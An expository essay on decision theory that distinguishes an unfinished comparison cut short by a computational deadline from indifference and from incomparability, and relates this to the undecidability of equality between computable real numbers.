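# Unfinished comparisons in decision theory: indecision, indifference and agents with limited computation

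## What is an unfinished comparison, and why does standard decision theory leave it out?

An unfinished comparison is a computation that is meant to find which of two options is better for an agent but stops before it has an answer. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard theory gives a precise account of what makes one option better than another, but it has no way to describe an agent that has started to work out which option is better and has run out of time. The nearest term it has is "indifferent", which means something else.

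### Options, expected utility and the three verdicts

An option is anything the agent could choose, and an outcome is anything that might happen to the agent as a result. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published 1954) illustrates the difference with an omelet in *Foundations of Statistics*. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is not. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelet but may waste a good egg. The outcome depends on both the option and the state of the egg, so Savage treats an option, which he calls an act, as a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world.

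The standard theory ranks options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of option X, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u gives the utility of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays as an example. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, so Cardiff is given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. A lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam then has an expected utility of 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 3/4. If the traveller finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as the ticket, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and on a scale from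 1 to 5 Bangkok would have a utility of 4, with the three cities in the same order.

Underneath the numbers lies a relation between options. Write X ≾ Y for "X is not preferred to Y", which in the standard theory amounts to "Y is at least as good as X". For any pair, each of the statements X ≾ Y and Y ≾ X is either true or false. When X ≾ Y is true and Y ≾ X is false, the agent strictly prefers Y; with the truth values swapped, it strictly prefers X. When both statements are true, the agent is indifferent, meaning that the two options are exactly equally good for it. That leaves the case in which both are false, and the completeness axiom forbids it: for every pair, at least one of the two statements must hold. (The forbidden case is a preference gap, a pair that the agent's values neither rank nor make equal.)

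So the theory allows three answers for any pair, just as one real number must be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has no single such utility function.

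### Three options and a deadline

A comparison procedure is a computation meant to find which of two options has the higher expected utility. When it finishes, it gives one of the three answers above, called a verdict. Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, and a fixed time to think. It measures utility on a scale from 0 to 10. For each option, it takes the possible outcomes one at a time, multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, and adds the result to a running total.

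When time runs out, it has not reached the end of any of its lists. For option A it has dealt with outcomes that together have a probability of 0.81, and the total stands at 4.2. The outcomes it has not looked at have a combined probability of 0.19. Each is worth at least 0 and at most 10, so together they can add anything from 0 to 1.9. The expected utility of A therefore lies between 4.2 and 6.1. The same reasoning gives bounds for B and C:

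| Option | Probability not yet dealt with | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 5.15 |
| B | 0.03 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.50 |

The agent has ruled out option C because C is worth at most 4.0, and A and B are each worth more than that even at their worst. It did so without learning C's exact value, so an agent can finish a comparison before it finishes calculating the options' values.

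For A and B, however, the procedure reached its time limit without a result (a timeout), and the comparison is undetermined. A could turn out to be worth 6.1 and B 5.0, making A better by 1.1, or A could be worth 4.2 and B 5.3, making B better by the same amount. They could also be equal.

A carelessly written program could easily report a tie in either of two ways. It might replace each range with its midpoint, get 5.15 for both, and return "equal". Or it might test whether A is certainly better, then whether B is certainly better, and return "equal" when both tests fail. Either way, the program reports that the agent is indifferent, though nothing the agent has computed supports this.

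The width of each range measures how much arithmetic the agent has left to do, not how risky the option is. Given the agent's probabilities and utilities, A and B each have one exact expected utility, which already accounts for risk by averaging over good and bad outcomes.

### An agent with no arithmetic left to do

The standard theory lacks a fourth answer for A and B partly because its defenders never offered the theory as a method for making decisions. Lopez-Wild collects some of their statements in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. The economist Milton Friedman and Savage held that people behave "as if" they calculated and compared expected utilities, and that this hypothesis should be judged by its predictions, whether or not people actually do the calculations. The philosopher James M. Joyce, discussing how agents should choose, writes, "No sensible person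 should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure." On his view, the theory gives a criterion for a right choice but leaves open how an agent arrives at that choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also distinguishes which act a rational agent chooses from the process that leads to the choice.

That separation raises a puzzle, described in the textbook, because an agent that always picks the best option without calculating would seem to need extraordinary luck. The answer is to assume logical omniscience, an idealisation in which an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes.

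The assumption comes from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose two premises, each with a probability above 0.99, together entail a conclusion. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, which has a probability below 0.02, so the conclusion must have a probability above 0.98, however long the proof. If the premises are certain, the conclusion must be too. The textbook's example is an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The factors are 181 and 457, which follows from simple facts of arithmetic that nearly everyone accepts. The rules of probability therefore imply that a rational person should be confident of the answer at once, but hardly anyone is.

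The idealisation removes the difficulty in comparing the three options. The expected utility of A is a sum of products of numbers that the agent already has, so its value follows from what the agent believes. A logically omniscient agent therefore knows the exact expected utilities of A and B, and which is larger, without having to work through a list and risk running out of time.

For such an agent, thinking would even be a mistake. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which turn is better and then take it. Sitting down leads at best to the better turn, so if the effort of computing reduces utility at all, taking that turn immediately has the higher expected utility. The argument is valid, and it shows how far the idealised agent is from one with a deadline, for whom computing may be the only way to learn which turn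 is better.

Chess is another example of this gap. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about the result would therefore end the game before the first move, with a resignation or an agreed draw.

Savage himself noted that a person his theory describes could not be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a proof could settle, and could give the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. He also admitted that nobody could weigh every possible plan in advance, even for a picnic. He kept the idealisation because he wanted a standard like that of logic, which people use to find inconsistencies in their beliefs even though nobody sees everything their beliefs imply. This is a good defence for judging finished answers. If the agent says that A is better and further arithmetic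 shows that B is, we can use the theory to identify the error. But at timeout the agent has no answer to check, so the standard gives it no guidance.

### Savage's wording and Simon's objection

Savage came close to the problem from another side when he tried to define preference. Roughly, he wrote, a person prefers one act to another if he would decide on it when only those two were available. But someone who finds the two equivalent will also pick one, so the choice alone doesn't show a preference. Savage suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one act, since a person who was really indifferent should then choose that act. He was not satisfied with this as a definition, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for that person. He was even less satisfied with asking people how they feel, because he wanted preference to be observable in decisions. He acknowledged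 the difficulty and went on to his axioms.

Savage's definitions depend on the phrase "is not preferred to". Nobody can prefer each of two acts to the other, so at least one of any two acts is not preferred to the other. Completeness therefore seems to follow from the meaning of "prefer". Under these definitions, two acts are equivalent when neither is preferred. A person who has not made up his mind also prefers neither, so if "not preferred" simply means that no preference exists yet, he counts as indifferent. The second careless program above does the same when it treats two failed tests as a tie.

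An agent that counts its unfinished comparisons as "not preferred" will sooner or later violate the other half of Savage's first postulate, transitivity. Transitivity requires that if X is not preferred to Y, and Y is not preferred to Z, then X is not preferred to Z. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, worth between 5.5 and 6.0. The agent has not found D better than A, which may be worth as much as 6.1, and it has not found A better than B. If "not found better" meant "not preferred", transitivity would imply that D is not preferred to B. But the agent does prefer D to B, because D is worth at least 5.5 and B at most 5.3.

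Savage did consider dropping completeness. He wrote that admitting some acts are incomparable would seem to express feelings of "indecision or vacillation" that people may be reluctant to identify with indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", with much loss of power and little gain in realism, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Others have since explored it, including Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), whose *Constructive Decision Theory* drops completeness and represents an agent by sets of probabilities and utility functions. They suggest that a set of utilities may reflect tastes that the agent has not had time to think through. The word "indecision" does not distinguish a person whose values contain no answer from one who has not yet found the answer they contain.

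In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has a stable system of preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best course open to him. The theory requires every outcome to be better than, as good as or worse than every other. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity can or do perform the computations involved. He proposed replacing economic man with an agent whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. He counted limits on computation among the constraints that define a rational choice, along with physical limits such as how fast the organism can move.

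Simon's chess example contains something like the missing fourth answer. Every position is objectively won, drawn or lost, but Simon observed that a player may only have analysed a position far enough to call it "won or drawn" or "drawn or lost". Calling it "drawn" means the player has concluded that it is a tie, whereas "won or drawn" means the player has ruled out a loss but doesn't yet know which of the other two results is right. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ variations. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried, because he searched only for clearly won positions and accepted a good move instead of looking for the best one.

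More than two decades later, in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) still judged that expected utility theory and game theory had clarified a great deal but, in most cases, had not produced advice that people or computers could use. He wrote that an agent can either simplify the problem until it can compute the best solution, or keep more of the real problem and accept a solution that is good enough. Both methods give a limited agent a way to act, but neither provides a way to describe a comparison that the agent began and could not complete.

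The agent with options A, B and C is in that position when its time runs out. It needs to report on A and B without claiming more than it has found. It is also unclear whether the deadline was a sensible place to stop, since a little more work on A might have settled the comparison. And the agent still has to choose A, choose B or do something else, without having determined how A and B compare.

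## How does an undetermined answer differ from indifference?

An agent that has run out of time while comparing A and B may behave like one that is indifferent between them, since both agents might pick an option at random. The difference appears when one option improves slightly or the agent gets more time.

### Three ways to have no preference

People say "I don't prefer either" for different reasons. They may have compared the options and found a tie, as with two envelopes that each hold a £10 note. They may still be working out the comparison, as the agent is with A and B. Or they may have a preference gap, which means their values don't determine an answer. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2007), in *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, give the example of two laptops, one faster and the other cheaper. A buyer who cares about speed and price but has no rate for trading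 one against the other can know everything about both laptops and still not rank them.

| State | Effect of a small improvement to one option | Effect of more computing | Can the answer change later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | The improved option is now better | None, since the comparison is finished | Only if the agent's beliefs or values change |
| Unfinished comparison | Usually none that the agent can detect | May show that one option is better, that they are equal, or that there is a gap | Yes, whenever more work produces an answer |
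| Preference gap | May leave the pair unranked | Cannot rank the pair, but may show that no ranking exists | Only if the agent's beliefs or values change |

Ties and gaps depend on what the agent believes and values, whereas whether a comparison is unfinished depends on how much of it the agent has worked through. Two options can therefore be tied while the comparison between them is unfinished, if the agent hasn't yet found out that they are equal.

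Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke (2003) make a similar distinction in *Preference Modelling*. Someone asked whether they prefer x to y may reply "I do not know" or "yes and no". Sometimes the preference is well defined but hard to establish, as when a buyer wants whichever item costs less but knows little about the prices. In other cases, the idea of preferring one to the other is unclear, however much the person knows. The economist Michael Mandler argues that the second case is common. In *Economics without Preferences*, he writes that incomplete preferences need not come from complexity or a shortage of information, because goods often don't supply different amounts of one common benefit.

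People also treat ignorance and indifference differently when they have a chance to learn more. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) gives the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons and is choosing between Mary's class of three at $20 a head and Carl's private lessons at $35. If asked which he prefers, he would probably say that he doesn't know and must attend the trial lessons first. If he thought the two offers were equivalent, he would flip a coin. Bob lacks evidence rather than computing time, but an agent that can still compute has the same reason not to flip a coin yet.

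### Why ignorance cannot be coded as equality

We can use the numbers from the earlier example to show that recording a timeout as a tie leads to a contradiction. Option A is worth between 4.2 and 6.1, and B between 5.0 and 5.3. Let B⁺ be option B with a bonus that adds exactly 0.1 to its expected utility, so B⁺ is worth between 5.1 and 5.4.

1. The comparison of A with B times out, and the program records that they are equal.
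2. The comparison of A with B⁺ also times out, and the program records that they are equal.
3. Two things equal to a third are equal to each other, so B and B⁺ must be equal.
4. The agent knows that B⁺ is better than B by 0.1.

The agent knows that B⁺ is better than B even though the ranges for their totals overlap. The remaining arithmetic is the same for both, so the agent knows the difference between the totals without knowing either one.

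A larger bonus makes the error worse. The agent can be sure that the improved B beats A only if the bonus exceeds 1.1, which puts the improved B's lowest possible value above 6.1. With a bonus of 1.0, the comparison still times out, and the program would treat B as equal to an option that is a full point better. At most one version of B can equal A, and the program cannot determine which version that is or whether it has tried it.

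The programmer David MacIver made the same argument with a more familiar decision in *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013), a blog post about the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem described earlier. He imagines someone who runs a school of 50 pupils in a poor area and can spend money on teachers or on lunches for children who would otherwise go hungry. The aim is to maximise the number of pupils who get at least one B grade. MacIver specifies this utility function so that nobody can blame the difficulty on unclear values.

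The school does worse with two teachers and no lunches than with one teacher and 20 lunches, but better than with one teacher and no lunches. (MacIver's post has nine teachers in this last case, which seems to be a slip.) If the school with one teacher loses its 20 lunches one at a time, at some point it stops being better than the school with two teachers and no lunches, but the person in charge can't say where. Over a wide middle range, the effect on grades is too hard to predict in the time available.

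Suppose that 8 lunches and 12 lunches both fall in this region, so the person in charge doesn't know whether one teacher and either number of lunches would be better than two teachers and no lunches. If not knowing meant being indifferent, both would be exactly as good as the two teachers, and therefore as good as each other. But 12 lunches are clearly better than 8, because more children eat and nothing else changes.

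In the comments on the post, Paul Crowley objected that the theorem can handle this case. For each combination of teachers and lunches, the person in charge can assign probabilities to the possible grades, calculate the expected number of pupils with a B, and choose the combination with the highest number. MacIver replied that such a ranking might exist but take too much computation to work out, so in practice we see only the part someone can work out in a reasonable time. In that part, "my decision procedure timed out" differs from "my decision procedure returned indifference". Crowley then said that the theorem applies only to logically omniscient agents and that decision theory for agents with limited reasoning is unsolved.

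MacIver maintained that limited evidence was also a problem, even for an infinitely fast computer. Crowley has the stronger argument here, at least within the standard theory. Expected utility is an average over what the agent doesn't know, so missing evidence alone does not leave two options uncompared. The comparison in MacIver's example stays open because the person in charge has not worked out the probabilities and the averages, and Crowley's objection does not refute this part of the example.

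### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have used small improvements to argue for the stronger claim that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. Savage's idea of adding a small bonus to one act was an early form of this test. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who prefers neither $1,000 to her virtue nor her virtue to $1,000. If she were indifferent, she would have to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the money and her virtue are incomparable.

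Ruth Chang's version from 2002 compares a career as a corporate lawyer with a career as a philosopher. Thomas Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets out the usual reasoning, which for these careers runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
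4. If the two original careers were equal, then by transitivity the improved legal career would be better than the philosophical one.
5. So the original careers are not equal.
6. So neither is better and they are not equal, and completeness fails.

Philosophers disagree about what the conclusion means. Joseph Raz takes it to show that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks that they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Others attribute the result to vagueness.

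Raleigh objects that the argument works equally well against transitivity. If we keep the first three claims and assume completeness instead of transitivity, the two original careers must be equal, since neither is better. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career, which is equal to the philosophical career. But the improved legal career is not better than the philosophical career, so transitivity fails. If the three claims about careers are true, transitivity and completeness cannot both be true, but the argument gives no reason to reject completeness rather than transitivity.

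It is also hard to find an independent reason to keep transitivity rather than completeness. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with intransitive preferences accepts every offer and ends up poorer. Raleigh notes that such arguments assume completeness, so they can't be used to decide which of the two to give up. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice. If that is right, the standard argument succeeds for anyone who accepts the first three claims, but it then depends on the intuition about transitivity.

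Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that a small worsening, or a change that makes no difference to value, can replace the small improvement in the argument. In one example, a music lover prefers neither Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009 nor a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. She finds Dylan's second Amsterdam concert exactly as good as his first, yet she prefers the second to the opera. If indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, because she would then also be indifferent between the second concert and the opera. Each type of change needs its own form of transitivity to prove that the original pair is unranked.

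Without transitivity, a complete ranking remains possible, because the improved legal career could be better than the original one while both are equal to the philosophical career. This ranking is odd, but it contains no cycle in which each option is strictly better than the next. Any complete ranking without such cycles has an option at least as good as all the others, so the agent can still choose optimally. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the argument cannot establish a gap by itself.

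They also consider a weaker condition than transitivity, called Suzumura consistency. If each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last option must not be strictly better than the first. Under this condition, at least one pair among the three careers must be unranked, though it need not be the original pair. Suppose the original two are equal. The improved legal career can't be equal to or worse than the philosophical one, because either would create a forbidden chain from the original legal career to the improved one. By the third claim, it isn't better either, so the philosophical career and the improved legal career must be unranked.

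### What the test shows about an unfinished comparison

The agent with options A, B and B⁺ seems to meet the conditions of the small-improvement argument. It has found neither A nor B better, it knows that B⁺ is better than B, and it has not found B⁺ better than A. But its values still rank every pair of options transitively, because each option has one exact expected utility.

The argument fails here because its first and third claims are about which option is better, and the agent knows only what it has found so far. Raleigh reports a similar reply from Donald Regan, who held in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting all the claims about a hard choice and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Regan's reply applies to a comparison that times out, whether or not he is right about careers.

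The test therefore separates an unfinished comparison from a known tie, but not from a gap. It also can't rule out that the options are equal. Suppose A and B are both worth 5.2. Then B⁺ is worth 5.3 and is better than A, but the agent hasn't computed enough to know this. Its failure to prefer B⁺ shows only that it didn't know A and B were tied.

Repeating the test after more computing gives better evidence. Suppose the agent works through more of A's outcomes and narrows its range to between 5.0 and 5.5. A bonus of just over 0.5 on B now settles the comparison, whereas before it took more than 1.1. The necessary bonus keeps shrinking as the agent computes more. An agent with a preference gap may have nothing left to compute and still find that a sizeable bonus does not settle the comparison. Mandler describes such an agent as having a band of valuations, meaning that it values a little more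 of a good at less than it would demand for giving up the same amount.

A bonus that stops shrinking doesn't prove that there is a gap, because the remaining calculation may be slow. The agent can be sure only after it has finished examining how its values apply to the two options and found that they give no ranking.

### Incomparability as a finished result

In decision analysis, the outranking methods developed by the operations researcher Bernard Roy compare options on several criteria and can classify two of them as incomparable. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) gives a simplified version of one such method, ELECTRE III. This version checks whether x is at least as good as y on enough criteria, and whether x is so much worse on some criterion that this vetoes the claim that x is at least as good overall.

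Their example has three criteria, and higher scores are better. Option x scores (0, 0, 2) and option y scores (1, 1, 0). An option counts as at least as good as the other if it matches or beats it on at least two criteria and does not fall short by 2 or more on any. Option x fails because it matches or beats y on only one criterion. Option y wins on two criteria but falls short by 2 on the last, so the veto applies. Neither option is at least as good as the other, so the method classes them as incomparable.

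This calculation is complete, since every score and every rule is known. Raising y's first two scores from 1 to 1.1, or even to 10, improves y but leaves the veto in place. Raising the third score from 0 to 0.1, however, removes the veto and makes y better than x. A small improvement can therefore make two incomparable options comparable if it affects the right criterion, which is another reason not to rely on one test.

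Cailloux and Destercke contrast this with methods that start from limited information about a person's preferences and draw only the conclusions that hold under every model compatible with it. Such a method may also leave a pair unranked, but the person could settle the ranking by answering more questions. If a program calls both results "incomparable", its user can't tell whether further questions would be useful or pointless.

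### Giving "undetermined" a value of its own

The simplest remedy is to give the comparison procedure a fourth possible output, "undetermined", besides the three verdicts. Later work may overwrite "undetermined" with any verdict. It should never overwrite "equal" while the agent's beliefs and values stay the same, unless the earlier calculation was wrong. (Whether a finite computation can ever confirm an exact tie is a separate problem.)

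The logician Stephen Kleene devised a three-valued logic that works in this way. A statement is true, false or, if a computation has not settled it, undefined. An "and" statement is false if either part is false, and true if both are true. An "or" statement is true if either part is true, and false if both are false. In every other case the result is undefined. If a later computation settles an undefined part, it never reverses a result that was already true or false.

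The agent can therefore draw some conclusions at the deadline. "C is at least as good as both A and B" is false, and further work cannot change that. "A is at least as good as both B and C" is undefined, because the agent has settled how A compares with C but not with B.

Kleene's rules also lose some information. They leave "A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A" undefined because both parts are undefined, even though completeness guarantees that at least one part is true for an agent with exact expected utilities. The agent has to store such general facts separately, along with its knowledge that B⁺ is better than B.

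If the agent's values may also have gaps, the output needs to distinguish those gaps from timeouts. In 1984, Roy and Vincke proposed incomparability as one of four basic relations, alongside strict preference, weak preference and indifference. In *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke (1995) rebuilt this scheme on a four-valued logic, in which the statement "x is at least as good as y" can be true, false, unknown, or both true and false. They order these values by how much information each contains, from "unknown" at the bottom to "both" at the top.

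A full comparison uses the statement in each direction, which gives ten possible relations if we ignore which option comes first. Six of them don't involve the value "both":

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Name of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Indifference |
| True | False | Strict preference |
| False | False | Incomparability |
| Unknown | Unknown | Weak incomparability |
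| True | Unknown | Semi-preference |
| False | Unknown | Semi-incomparability |

At the deadline, A and B are weakly incomparable, meaning that the agent has no answer in either direction. The name is misleading because it suggests a milder form of incomparability.

Suppose the agent does more work on A and finds that its value is at least 5.3, the highest possible value of B. The agent now has a semi-preference for A, because it knows that A is at least as good as B but not whether they are equal. Simon's chess player who has analysed a position as "won or drawn" has the same kind of partial result. The agent can safely choose A, but a program with only one value for "undetermined" would discard this information.

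Semi-incomparability shows why it matters whether an agent's values can contain gaps. Suppose the agent has found that A is not at least as good as B. If its values rank every pair, B must be better and the agent can stop comparing them. If its values may contain gaps, it must still find out whether B is at least as good as A.

The value "both" represents conflicting information, as when one criterion supports a claim and another counts against it. Tsoukìas, in *A first order, four-valued, weakly paraconsistent logic*, stresses that the logic distinguishes this hesitation from hesitation due to missing information. A correct procedure that compares exact expected utilities should never return "both", so the value would indicate an error in an agent that uses one. It is more useful in methods with many criteria. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) extends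 the approach to seven values, some of which can be merged back into the original four.

### Unknown pairs and incomparable pairs

Authors don't agree on what to call these states, and the same term can mean an unfinished comparison in one work and a missing preference in another. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) defines incomparability as a lack of information, unlike indifference, which is information that two options are equally preferred. Pini and colleagues use "incompleteness" for missing knowledge and "incomparability" for a pair that the agent does not rank. But *Aggregating incomplete pairwise preferences by weight* (2019) is about preferences that are themselves incomplete, not preferences that we only partly know.

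Pini and colleagues allow five entries for each pair of options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, they are incomparable, or the relation is unknown. An unknown entry may turn out to be any of the other four if the result is consistent. For example, if an agent prefers A to D and D to B, the entry for A and B can only become "A is better", with no further computation or questions needed.

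They then ask which options could win once the unknown entries are filled in. An option is a possible winner if at least one way of filling them in leaves it unbeaten, and a necessary winner if every way does. They developed these ideas for combining the preferences of several agents, but we can also apply them to the single agent with options A, B and C.

The agent knows that A and B are both better than C. If it records the relation between A and B as unknown, both are possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner, because either might be worse than the other. If it records them as equal or incomparable, both become necessary winners. Anyone relying on that wrong entry would conclude that choosing A cannot be a mistake, when B may be better by as much as 1.1.

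Keeping the unknown entries can make winners hard to compute when many agents are involved. Pini and colleagues prove that deciding whether a candidate is a possible winner is NP-complete under the single transferable vote, an election system that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. No known method can therefore do it quickly in every case, even if every voter has a complete ranking and only the record of the rankings is incomplete. Pini and colleagues give a fast method for systems that decide each pair of candidates separately and never penalise a candidate for gaining support. Collecting preferences can stop once the possible and necessary winners are the same, but under a system such as the single transferable vote, checking this may take more computation than is available.

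## Can a finite computation show that two options are equal?

A finite computation can show that some pairs of options are equal, but no program can do this for every pair. The agent comparing A and B has a finite list of outcomes for each, so with enough time it could calculate both totals and compare them. Other expected utilities come from calculations that never end. A gamble may have infinitely many outcomes, such as a prize that depends on how many times a coin lands heads before the first tails. The utility of a sum of money may be its logarithm, whose decimals usually go on forever. A program can calculate such a value as accurately as anyone likes without ever writing it out in full.

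### Numbers known through narrowing bounds

The French mathematician Émile Borel described numbers of this kind around 1912, as Avigad and Brattka (2012) recount in *Computability and analysis*. He called a number computable if, for every whole number n, we can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. Alan Turing made the idea precise in 1936 by defining what a machine can calculate. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, use a version in which a program for the number x takes any n and returns a fraction qₙ such that

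|x − qₙ| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

The fraction qₙ₊₁ therefore gives a lower and an upper bound for x that are 2⁻ⁿ apart. With a program of this kind for each option's expected utility, an agent can compare A and B as follows:

1. Start with n = 1.
2. Compute a range of width 2⁻ⁿ for A's value and another for B's.
3. If A's lowest possible value is above B's highest, return "A is better". If B's lowest is above A's highest, return "B is better".
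4. Otherwise, increase n by 1 and go back to step 2.

This procedure stops whenever the values differ. Suppose A is better by a gap g. A's lowest possible value is at most 2⁻ⁿ below its true value, and B's highest is at most 2⁻ⁿ above its own, so the ranges no longer overlap once 2 × 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than g. If A and B are equal, both ranges contain their shared value in every round, so they always overlap and the procedure runs forever.

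Computing two unequal numbers precisely enough will show that they differ, but in general nobody knows beforehand how much precision is needed. If an agent has compared two options for a thousand rounds without an answer, they may be equal or differ very slightly. Borel noticed this asymmetry between equality and inequality, and called equality the first problem in the theory of computable numbers.

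### Why no better procedure exists

If the program returned "equal" because the ranges still overlapped after many rounds, it would again record a timeout as a tie. David MacIver points out in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory* that the program would give the same answer for any other values in those ranges, including unequal ones.

*The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) gives a more general reason. If a program can confirm that a number has some property, all numbers close enough to it must have the property too, because the program uses only an approximation. A program working from approximations can confirm that the difference between A and B is positive, since all numbers close enough to a positive number are also positive, but it can't confirm that the difference is exactly zero.

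A cleverer program might read the code that produces the approximations instead of merely running it. Turing's halting problem rules this out as a general solution. Turing proved that no program can examine every other program and correctly determine whether it will eventually stop. Take any program P, let B be worth exactly 5, and define the value of A as follows:

- If P halts at step n, A is worth 5 + 2⁻ⁿ.
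- If P never halts, A is worth 5.

A's value is computable even if nobody knows whether P halts. We can find it to within 2⁻ᵏ by running P for k steps. If P has halted by then, the step at which it halted gives A's exact value. If it hasn't, A's value is at least 5 but less than 5 + 2⁻ᵏ, so 5 is a close enough approximation.

A program that could always determine whether two computable numbers are equal would also solve the halting problem. Given A and B, it would return "equal" if P never halts and "not equal" if P halts. No program can do this for every P, so no such equality test exists. The logician H. Gordon Rice proved this in the 1950s. Escardo (2000) points out in *Inequality tests in real number computation* that the result holds for every workable way of representing real numbers on a computer.

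Suppose P searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so A and B are equal if and only if the conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would therefore also prove that A and B are equal. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which rules out only a single program that gives the right answer for every pair.

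The same difficulty arises even if the agent is willing to choose either option in a tie, because it still needs a program that always names an option at least as good as the other. If A and B are equal, a program working from approximations would have to stop at some round and name one of them, say A. It would also name A if B were better by an amount too small to show by that round.

Finding the value of the better option is easier than naming that option, because the agent can approximate both values and take the larger approximation. Escardo explains that a rule with two cases can be computable if both cases give the same result at the boundary between them. The rule "return A's value if A is at least as good, otherwise return B's value" meets this condition because the two values are equal at a tie. The rule "return the name of the better option" does not, because "A" and "B" are different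 answers even at a tie.

Lee and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for problems that include linear programming, choosing an investment portfolio and training neural networks. In these problems, a tiny change in the inputs can make the best solution jump by a distance κ. They show that no program can get within a fixed distance smaller than κ/2 of the best solution for all inputs, even where a program can calculate how good the best solution is. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) reports another case from the theory of data compression. An algorithm may still converge on the best solution, but in general no program can determine when it is close enough to stop.

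### The cost of a near-tie

If two options differ only slightly, the agent will eventually be able to tell which is better, but it may have to wait a long time. With ranges of width 2⁻ⁿ, a gap of 0.001 is sure to show by round 11, when the width is about 0.00049 and twice that is less than 0.001. Each halving of the gap adds about one round. This adds little work if every round takes the same amount, but if each round takes twice as much work as the last, halving the gap roughly doubles the total.

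Random sampling is much slower. Suppose the agent can't calculate the expected utilities directly but can simulate the options, and the utility of a simulated outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The average of N samples has a standard error of 1/√N, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(2/N). For the gap g to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

N = 8/g²

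samples of each option. A gap one tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as many samples:

| Gap between A and B | Round by which the ranges must separate | Samples per option for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 8 million |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 800 million |

These sample sizes don't guarantee an answer. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference will be smaller than that about half the time. An agent also can't keep sampling until the difference exceeds two standard errors, because if the options are tied, chance will eventually produce such a difference and the agent will wrongly conclude that one option is better.

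The computation needed to find the better of two options grows without limit as the gap between their values approaches zero. The agent therefore works hardest on the choices that matter least, since it loses only that gap if it picks the worse option. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has argued that the time a physical device needs to make such a choice similarly has no upper limit.

### Preferences that a program can list

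The same asymmetry appears if we start with an agent's preferences instead of its utilities. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but not that anyone can calculate it. In the holiday example, it implies that exactly one chance of Cardiff makes the lottery ticket as good as Bangkok, but it doesn't give a way to find that chance. Lopez-Wild proves a version of the theorem in which a program can compute the utility function from the preferences.

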